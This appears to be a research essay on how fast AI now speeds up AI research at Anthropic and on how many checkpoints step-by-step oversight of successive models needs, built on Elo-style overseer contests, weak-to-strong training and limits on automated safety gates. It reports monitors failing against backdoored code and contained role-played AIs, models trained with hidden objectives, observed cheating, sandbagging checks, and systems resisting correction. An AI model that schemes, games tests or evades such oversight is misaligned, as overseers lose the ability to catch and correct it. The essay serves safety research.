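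Training runs can also overlap, so the gap between finishing dates is a poor measure of how fast one generation helps to build the next. If training a leading system still takes about three months, as in Forethought's 2025 estimate, a run that finished at the start of September began in early June, before Model 2 was ready. Model 2 could have helped with the last stages of Model 3, but the first run it could have helped plan from the beginning would have finished in October at the earliest. On these assumptions, a full cycle of one model helping to build another takes about three months, even though a new model appears every five weeks.

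The overlap is a problem for reviewers. If they had started examining Model 2 in mid-July and found a serious fault in its training method ten weeks later, Model 3 would already have been finished and Model 4 nearly finished, perhaps with the same fault. Stopping Model 2 from doing research would not have helped with either. The reviewers would have needed the authority to stop runs already in progress, or Anthropic would have had to delay each run until the review of the previous model ended.

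### What release dates miss

Public releases suggest a much slower rhythm, at least if we count new whole version numbers:

| Company | Models | Gaps in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29 |
| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023), Gemini 2 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 12, 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 8, 14, 13 |

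Version numbers are marketing decisions and hide most of the progress. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, which were a bigger change than many releases that got a new version number. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, or one model every two to three months. Some of these were smaller updates or were available only to selected customers, so the time between generations depends on which releases count as one.

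Even the shorter gaps overstate the time reviewers have. Companies never release some models, such as Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August with no plan to release it. A reviewer who followed the release calendar would never have examined it. Toner and colleagues found that companies also use new models in their own research before releasing them. When METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Model 2 had been complete for about two months.

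The public record also hides changes in the pace of progress. Including internal models makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before, though Mowshowitz writes that one can argue this from released models alone. Earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly above trend on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, and about on trend at an 80% success rate.

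Faster growth in public scores is also weak evidence about what caused it. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it studied, but it attributed the change to reasoning models, which are trained in a new way, rather than to AI doing the research.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, which may not be typical. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, but a target date doesn't show how far apart its internal models are. If OpenAI and Google also keep their strongest models internal, their release dates also overstate the time between their model generations, by an amount outsiders can't calculate.

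### How much of the research AI does

How quickly the gaps shrink from here depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw some signs that such contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

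The strongest evidence concerns engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. Anthropic also reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

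Anthropic's staff were also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every economic model he tried. Other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions. If agents write longer code than people do for the same job, the eightfold figure overstates how much they achieve.

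Staff's own estimates are higher and less reliable. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into them and a speedup for individuals doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey sample was small, and METR's earlier work had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

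Poll answers can also be ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a precise version of an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours of working time for each hour that passes, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls this very unlikely for Mythos.

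AI has done worst at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and Anthropic's internal models are probably better than Opus 4.8. But the result fits Anthropic's own account that AI's execution is ahead of its judgement.

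In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research to be in line with current trends. That assessment covers a released model, so it doesn't establish what Models 2 to 4 can do.

Judgement may not improve much with current methods. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether these methods can close the gap, The Decoder reported. But it argues that progress would still compound, because most advances between major breakthroughs are the kind of incremental work Claude already does well.

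### Whether the acceleration will compound

Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws the most alarming conclusion from METR's findings. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

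Cotra first asks how much AI must be speeding up people's work to double the overall pace. Growth in training computation has not accelerated, so better algorithms must supply the whole increase. If computation and algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth, algorithms must now improve three times as fast, raising their contribution from 0.5 to 1.5 while computation's stays at 0.5. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three times.

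If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, as Forethought also assumes, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find more quickly than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now multiplies labour by about ten, close to the 12 times that staff reported. She pictures this as every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

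The agreement between the two figures is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to METR's uncertain starting number. With half of the old growth coming from algorithms, and before any allowance for harder ideas, the required speed-up in labour is:

| Overall pace | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

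METR would not be surprised by any overall pace in the table. The slowest would require researchers to get only modest help, close to Kwa's lower bound, while the fastest would require twice as much help as even the staff polls suggest.

If extra labour could at most double research output, as in the earlier pessimistic case, AI could not have tripled the rate of algorithmic progress unless the company also had many more chips for experiments. So METR's central estimate, if it's right, is evidence against the tightest bottlenecks. METR found no significant limits on algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

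How fast would progress have to compound to reach superintelligence in a year? The formula from the worked example gives a rough answer. If algorithms used to contribute half of a tenfold gain each year, they doubled in efficiency about every seven months. At three times that pace, they double every 2.4 months. The time needed for six tenfold steps then depends on $N$, the number of doublings after which the pace itself doubles:

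| $N$ | Time for six steps from better algorithms |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 months |
| 5 | 16 months |
| 20 | almost 3 years |

Only the first row fits within a year. An $N$ of 3 would need an $r$ of 1.5 even if extra researchers duplicated no work. Forethought's median inputs give an $N$ of 20. The formula also assumes that AI already does all the research and that the six steps start from human level, neither of which is true yet. Growth in training computation, however, would add to the total.

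The most concrete reason to expect a smaller speedup is that people still do some of the work. If a tenth of the work needed a person working at the old speed, AI could make the whole at most ten times faster, however good it became at the rest. On Cotra's central estimate, Anthropic's researchers have already reached that limit. To go much faster, the company would have to give AI the tasks for which its judgement is weakest.

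Forecasts based on automation are somewhat slower than Cotra's. Mowshowitz cites Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. On that path, the takeoff would start about when Cotra's extrapolation has it finishing. Mowshowitz himself thinks a naive extrapolation points to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, and he sees METR's finding as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

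Past forecasts have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, both underestimated a change already happening inside the company.

Anthropic's index could help show fairly soon whether progress is holding at twice its old pace or continuing to accelerate. With an $N$ of 5 and the starting pace above, algorithmic progress would double in speed again in about nine months, by the summer of 2027. If progress stays at twice the old pace, a tenfold step will still take about six months then.

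## How many checkpoints does step-by-step oversight need?

At Anthropic's recent pace, reviewers could examine a new internal model every five weeks or wait about six months for a full tenfold step. Frequent checkpoints keep each step small, but each one is another point where reviewers might approve a system they should have stopped. The better schedule depends on how fast the chance of a mistake rises with step size.

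Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model this trade-off mathematically in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They call the strategy nested scalable oversight and calculate how many steps give it the best chance of success.

### A ladder of contests

The model treats each checkpoint as a contest. An overseer tries to catch or stop a system that has bad aims, and the overseen system tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. If the overseer's rating is $E_o$ and the overseen system's is $E_s$, the overseer wins with probability

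$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_s-E_o)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the overseen system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one contest in eleven.

Engels and colleagues take each AI model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Each model also has two ratings for each type of contest, one as overseer and one as the overseen system. A higher general rating usually brings a higher contest rating, unless the system is too weak to play at all or so strong that extra ability doesn't help, as with a perfect player of noughts and crosses.

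On the ladder, each system that passes its contest becomes the overseer in the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole ladder works is the product of the chances at each step. If there are four steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole ladder has about a 66% chance.

### The best size of step

Let $D$ be the distance between the first overseer and the final system, now measured in points of general rating, and let $n$ be the number of equal steps that cover it. In the simplest case, one more point of general ability adds one point to a system's contest rating in either role. Let $A$ be the overseer's head start, the number of points by which it outrates an overseen system of equal general ability. At each step, the overseen system gains $D/n$ points from its greater ability and loses $A$, so the ladder succeeds with probability

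$$P(n) = \left(1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

If the head start is large, each step has only a small chance of failing, and the small chances nearly add up:

$$\text{chance of failure} \approx n \cdot 10^{D/(400n)} \cdot 10^{-A/400}.$$

The last factor is the same for every $n$, so the best number of steps is the one that makes $n \cdot 10^{D/(400n)}$ smallest. Its logarithm is $\ln n + D\ln 10/(400n)$, and the slope of that expression is zero when

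$$n = \frac{D \ln 10}{400} \approx \frac{D}{174}.$$

The ideal step is therefore about 174 Elo points, however long the ladder is. A chess player rated that far above an opponent can expect to score about 73%. Engels and colleagues found a gap of 170 points between Llama 3 70B and ChatGPT-4o, the strongest model they tested.

| Distance | Ideal $n$ | Best whole number | How many times likelier failure is with one big step |
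|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 2.3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 points | 5.8 | 6 | 20 |
| 2,000 points | 11.5 | 12 | 3,200 |

The last column applies only while every chance of failure is small. Intermediate checkpoints help a little over short distances, but over long ones they turn a hopeless strategy into a plausible one.

The exact number matters less than the table suggests. Take a distance of 1,000 points and a head start of 1,000, which means that the overseer loses to an opponent of equal ability about once in 317 contests:

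| Steps | Size of each step | Chance that the ladder succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 points | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 90% |
| 3 | 333 | 94% |
| 6 | 167 | 95% |
| 12 | 83 | 94% |
| 20 | 50 | 92% |
| 53 | 19 | 83% |

Adding a second step brings most of the benefit, and any number of steps from three to 12 comes within about a percentage point of the best result. With 53 steps, the overseer faces so many contests that even very small risks add up.

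The model also assumes that the odds at a checkpoint depend only on the two players. In a takeoff of fixed length, more checkpoints leave less time for each, and a hurried overseer presumably does worse. The best number of steps would then be lower than the formula gives. Since the curve is so flat, merging neighbouring checkpoints to allow longer reviews could well be worthwhile.

### From Elo points to tenfold steps

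The ladder's length is in Elo points, while a takeoff's length is usually in tenfold steps of effective compute. The exchange rate between them is unclear, and the number of checkpoints depends on it. For a takeoff of six tenfold steps:

| Value of one tenfold step | Whole distance | Ideal number of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 600 points | 3 or 4 |
| 174 points | 1,040 | 6 |
| 300 points | 1,800 | 10 |
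| 400 points | 2,400 | 14 |

Six checkpoints, one per tenfold step, are ideal if each step is worth 174 points. The final system would then be about 1,040 points above the human-level one, roughly the difference between a good club player and the world chess champion. That seems modest for far-superhuman AI, so the ideal number may well be higher. In the accelerating takeoff described earlier, 12 checkpoints would leave only four days for the last review.

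Even an ideal ladder needs a very large head start. At the best step size, the chance of failure is about $n \times 2.7 \times 10^{-A/400}$. To keep the total risk of a six-step ladder below 1%, the overseer must lose to an equally capable opponent no more than about once in 1,600 contests. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators set similar numerical limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The limit for reactor core damage is one event in 10,000 years of operation. Applying a one-in-10,000 limit to the whole ladder would require the overseer to lose no more than about once in 160,000 contests.

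### When extra steps make things worse

Without a head start ($A = 0$), dividing the distance into smaller steps lowers the chance of success. Over $n$ steps, that chance is $1/(1+x)^n$, where $x = 10^{D/(400n)}$. With more than one step, expanding $(1+x)^n$ gives $1 + x^n$ plus other positive terms. Since $x^n$ equals $10^{D/400}$ for any number of steps, the denominator always exceeds $1 + 10^{D/400}$, its value for a single step. If the overseen system has the head start, $x^n$ grows with every added step, so the chance of success is even lower.

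With no head start and a distance of 400 points, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 6% with two, 3% with three and 0.03% with ten. Smaller steps can at best make each contest even, and with ten steps the overseer has to win ten nearly even contests in a row.

One step is the best choice in this case, but a 9% chance of success is a poor basis for building anything dangerous. People may also be able to leave the stronger system unbuilt, an option the model omits. A small head start doesn't help much. With a head start of 200 points and a distance of 1,000, the best ladder has four steps and succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for a single step.

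Overseers and the systems they oversee may also gain unequally from extra ability. If overseers gain more, later steps become easier to oversee, and adding steps helps. If the overseen systems gain more, oversight can work at the early steps and fail near the end, where failure matters most. A developer would then see a series of successful checkpoints just before oversight became likely to fail.

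### Four games

To estimate these quantities, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other in early 2025. They then calculated how well a ladder with the best number of steps would do over a distance of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance that the ladder succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group of six | 13.5% |
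| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI contained in a role-play | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, probably because the two debaters argue against each other. In the code game, the overseen systems gained more from extra ability than the overseers did. As the gap in ability grows, the best number of oversight steps there goes from one to two and then back to one. Stronger models planted working flaws more often, but their working flaws were no harder to spot.

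These are toy settings, and the percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The researchers instructed the models to act as opponents, so no model had hidden aims of its own. The general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the 400-point results extend the fitted lines beyond any pair of models tested. The overseers had no human help and no special training for their role. The opponents' task was easier than in reality in some ways and harder in others. For example, the planted flaws were often obvious to human readers.

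Engels and colleagues measured single contests and multiplied the resulting probabilities, rather than testing a full sequence of oversight steps. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which properties an oversight method needs (a head start for the overseer, and ability that helps the overseer more than its opponent) than about how likely the strategy is to work.

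### Whether errors add up

If the steps are independent, small differences in reliability matter a great deal over a long ladder:

| Chance of success at each checkpoint | 6 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 99% | 98% |

Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a half-life, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50%. The half-life is 13 or 14 checkpoints if each carries a 5% risk, and 69 if each carries a 1% risk. If a company held a checkpoint every five weeks, those half-lives would be about 16 months and six and a half years. Longer intervals lengthen the half-life, but only if the risk per checkpoint stays the same when each step is larger.

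The product rule treats every missed fault as final. In practice, a fault that passes from one generation to the next gives later reviewers another chance to find it, provided that it does no irreversible harm in the meantime. How much those extra chances are worth depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Imagine a fault that a single review misses 30% of the time. The middle column assumes that each review misses it independently. The last column assumes that one such fault in ten is invisible to every reviewer, with the same 30% for the first review:

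| Reviews so far | Missed, if reviews are independent | Missed, if one fault in ten is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10% |

If reviews share a blind spot, the first three find nearly everything that reviews of that kind would find, and the next three add almost nothing. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI reviewers with the same data and training methods to share blind spots. In that case, replacing one of the later reviews with a different kind of examination would help far more than adding another of the same kind.

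The product rule underestimates safety when reviews share blind spots. If six reviews each fail 5% of the time and always fail together, the chance that none fails is 95%, compared with 74% if they fail independently. The chance is higher only because the first review's result determines the other five, which therefore add no protection.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluator's blind spots can grow as AI systems improve themselves. An automated evaluator that rewards finished tasks but overlooks broken permission rules may keep favouring updates that break those rules. If developers then revise the evaluator using outputs it approved earlier, each revision may reinforce the blind spot.

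### Errors that repair themselves

Christiano has argued that small errors need not add up if AI systems are *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction and help people to make it. A corrigible system that has slightly misunderstood what people want will ask questions, point out doubtful decisions and accept changes, so its successors should be closer to what people want. On this view, people don't have to get every detail right at the first checkpoint, as long as the system starts out corrigible enough.

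A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let each generation pass on a proportion $\rho$ of the error that it inherited and add one new unit of its own. The accumulated error is then:

| $\rho$ | After 6 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (half is repaired each time) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 (errors only add up) | 6 | 20 |
| 1.25 (errors grow) | 11 | 343 |

When $\rho$ is a half, a ladder with 20 generations ends with no more error than one with six, so people can add checkpoints even if each generation brings new faults. When errors grow from one generation to the next, a long ladder is dangerous, and the early checkpoints matter most because the errors they miss have the most time to grow.

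Christiano's argument implies that $\rho$ is below 1 for a corrigible system. The argument is strongest for errors that somebody can notice, because willingness to accept correction doesn't repair an error that neither the reviewers nor the system recognise. Shared blind spots therefore limit this mechanism too. An error can also make the system see correction as an obstacle, and it will then resist the next correction, however small its other errors are. Each step therefore has to be small enough that training cannot take a system from slightly mistaken to unwilling to be corrected. The contest model doesn't include this reason for small steps.

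There is little evidence about $\rho$. In the Hyperagents experiment, the planted instruction survived later rounds of improvement on clean material, so for that fault $\rho$ was close to 1. But nobody reviewed the system between rounds, and the agent had no reason to treat the instruction as a mistake.

Errors can also build up when every checkpoint works as designed. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a simple example. A test has ten tasks and a time limit. The first program can solve all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the program fast enough to score on one more task but unable to solve another. Every update passes the test, and after five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the program can solve only five of the ten tasks.

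The example is artificial, but short reviews plausibly have the same weakness, because they measure what shows up quickly. Moser and colleagues recommend using a fixed budget for each round and occasionally evaluating with a much larger budget, which would reveal the lost tasks. For step-by-step oversight, that suggests many brief checkpoints and a few long ones. The long ones should compare the newest system with an early one as well as with its predecessor.

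### What the limits on gates mean for a short ladder

Several theorists have asked whether an automated check, or gate, can approve improvements indefinitely without ever letting through something bad. Moser and colleagues show that no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. In their proof, a candidate program consults the gate about itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that stacking supervisors doesn't escape such limits.

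These are worst-case results about guarantees over all possible programs. Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee for gates that limit the length of each test and the number of candidates, but it covers only the score that the gate can measure. They also note that their theorems don't cover gates that consult a human, which leaves open whether human judgement can succeed where automation fails.

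*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) analyzes a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself, based on some measured features. Safe and unsafe changes overlap on those features, so the gate sometimes errs. There is any chance of avoiding unsafe changes forever only if the risks of accepting one at each step add up to a finite total. The risk per step must therefore keep shrinking, which makes the gate stricter. Scrivens proves that, for a broad class of schedules for reducing this risk, the gate becomes strict so quickly that it accepts only a finite number of safe improvements, however long the system runs.

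A ladder with six to 20 steps doesn't need unlimited progress, and here the paper's formula for a finite number of steps is more useful than its headline. Let $B$ be the total risk allowed over $N$ steps, and let $\Delta$ be the separation between safe and unsafe systems on the test, in standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, the best possible gate spreads the risk evenly and accepts a safe system with probability

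$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a total risk of 5%, this gives:

| Separation $\Delta$ | Safe systems accepted, 6 steps | Safe systems accepted, 20 steps | Safe candidates needed for six approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% | about 270,000 |
| 2 | 35% | 21% | 39 |
| 3 | 73% | 58% | 9 |
| 4 | 95% | 88% | 7 |

If the test separates safe from unsafe systems by three standard deviations, the theorem hardly matters for six steps. The developers would need to build about nine safe candidates to get six approvals, which takes time and money but doesn't stop progress. At a separation of one standard deviation, the strategy fails even over six steps, so the failure doesn't depend on the theorem, which is about infinitely many steps. Scrivens concedes that an ordinary classifier may be good enough for up to about 100 steps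 if the allowed risk is fairly high.

The 5% is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every candidate is unsafe. If only one in five were, the expected number of unsafe approvals would be a fifth as high. But the formula is optimistic in assuming that the separation stays the same at every step, which scheming systems would have reason to prevent. Scrivens reports measured separations below 0.1 in three physical control systems. At that level, a gate in a six-step ladder would accept about 1% of safe candidates. Random changes to a controller are a poor stand-in for newly trained AI models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a test separates safe from unsafe candidates well.

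The theorem becomes relevant when a system improves through thousands of small changes to its own tools, memory and instructions. Scrivens calculates that, for a separation of 1 and one expected unsafe approval, the best gate could accept at most 87 of a million safe changes. Anyone who puts each small change through a separate automated gate faces this limit. Grouping the changes into a few generations avoids most of this limit but makes each step larger.

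Scrivens's own solution is to prove that a change is safe instead of estimating its safety from features. If a system is known to be safe by some margin, and changes below a certain size can't use up that margin, then those changes are safe. In a demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, "safe" meant only that the model's score for predicting text didn't get more than twice as bad. This kind of proof couldn't replace a checkpoint without a comparable definition of "not scheming".

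### Training a strong system with a weak one

Experiments on something close to step-by-step oversight go back to 2023, when OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested whether a weak AI model could train a stronger one. The weak model labelled examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learned from those labels. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap the strong model recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a score of 70% after training on the weak model's labels recovers half the gap.

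The stronger models almost always outperformed their weak teachers. On standard language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align AI today, the models usually recovered about a tenth.

The OpenAI team also tried bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains an even larger one. They used two intermediate sizes, so the process took three steps. This worked much better than a single big step on chess puzzles, especially for the largest models. It helped only a little on language tasks and didn't help at all on predicting people's preferences.

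Intermediate steps help when larger steps make supervision worse. In chess, the strong model recovered much of the performance gap when its teacher was nearly as large but very little when its teacher was far smaller, so smaller steps helped. In the other two settings, a larger size difference between teacher and student did no extra harm, so intermediate steps had nothing to fix. Extra steps help in the contest model, as they did in chess, because the overseer's odds get worse quickly as the step grows.

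These experiments also give some measurements of how errors pass from one system to the next. The strong student models copied some of their teachers' mistakes, as expected from training to imitate, but given the same training, larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. This mild form of self-repair is encouraging, but it involved wrong answers that the student had the knowledge to reject, which it would not have if the error were about what people want.

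Changing the training method helped more on the language tasks than bootstrapping did. The researchers rewarded the strong model for keeping its confident answers when they conflicted with the weak labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% in a single step. A better method can replace several intermediate steps, at least where the strong model can already answer correctly.

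Later work has qualified these results. EleutherAI, a research group focused on open AI models, found the basic effect across 21 language datasets with smaller open models, but most of its attempts to improve on it failed. Only the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that training on biased weak labels doesn't in general remove the bias, even in combination with what the strong model learned before. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak teacher and the training objective set the main limits. It recommends an accurate teacher with realistic confidence in its answers and advises against training the student for too long. Both theories suggest that repeating a flawed step doesn't correct the flaw.

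The most successful ladder so far comes from Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to read the weak model's internal activity and estimate which of its answers were right, and they used only the most trustworthy answers for training. On chess puzzles, they went from a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to one with 14 billion:

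| Method | Puzzles solved by the largest model |
|---|---|
| Several steps, no filtering | 39.1% |
| One step, with filtering | 44.1% |
| Several steps, with filtering | 48.2% |

Adding intermediate steps to the filtered method added four percentage points, and adding the filter to the stepwise method added nine. One filtered step also did better than a series of unfiltered steps. If the same is true of checkpoints, a developer short of time should cut some steps before lowering the quality of the checks.

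The filter needs examples with known correct answers, but these can come from a different set of problems of the same kind. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions and it worked on others, but it became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Reviewers checking a system for scheming have no comparable set of known answers from equally capable systems. They could create some by deliberately training models to have hidden aims and checking whether the filter finds them. But using the filter to detect hidden aims that arose on their own in a more capable system would be a similar change of task, so it might be less reliable there too.

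## How long does one review take?

Replacing many hurried checkpoints with a few good ones works only if people know how long a good one takes. The reviews on record lasted from three days to about six months, depending mostly on what the reviewers were trying to find out.

### From three days to six months

OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4 before it launched the model in 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its models, and that some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

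Short tests tend to produce hedged results. METR reported that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have elicited better performance. The British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 called their findings preliminary for similar reasons. A few days of testing can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one in that time is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

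Better information can make up for some of the missing time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote as it worked. This helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also relies on models continuing to reason in words that people and other models can follow.

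In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an exercise in which they trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the scoring systems used to train it. They gave four teams up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The exercise was also easier than reviewing a real model, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data held clues to it.

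METR has taken much longer to review companies' arguments about their own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on 28 October 2025, five months after the release of Claude Opus 4, one of the two models it covered. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion also held for future models within a stated scope. One review could therefore cover several generations of models, provided the later ones resemble the first. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

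The next such review was quicker. METR (2026) examined a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, received a revised version on 3 March, and published its findings on 12 March, 29 days after the first version. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research on 8 May, at least 69 days later if the report came out in February. It issued an original and an updated review because Anthropic was changing the report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR set a fixed window of four weeks to examine the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

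These calendar times include waiting, drafting and negotiation, so they overstate the work involved. But they understate the time step-by-step oversight would need, because in each of METR's reviews of a company report, people were already using the models and nobody had to decide whether a system was fit to help build its successor.

### July's models and November's verdict

METR's assessment of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how far a careful review can fall behind. The report's dates come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The assessment's dates come from uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary.

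| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off for the models that the report covers | 0 |
| 12 August | METR starts its assessment | 28 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes a review of the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 29 October | METR finishes its assessment | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its verdict on the section on automated research | 113 |

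METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold is the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the public learned of it almost four months late.

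By the time METR gave its verdict, Anthropic had released several newer public models and finished at least two newer internal ones, Model 3 and Model 4. It may also have finished Model 2, depending on when in July that model's training ended. At 1.9 times the old pace of a tenfold increase a year, effective compute grows about fourfold in 113 days. The verdict therefore covered systems well behind those then helping with the research.

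METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day, but its conclusion was much more up to date because it measured the pace of progress up to October. A trend depends on many models, so METR could use its data on each new model as it arrived, whereas a judgement about one model goes out of date when the next replaces it. Reviewers who are short of time could therefore track trends continuously and save deep examinations for the systems that depart from them.

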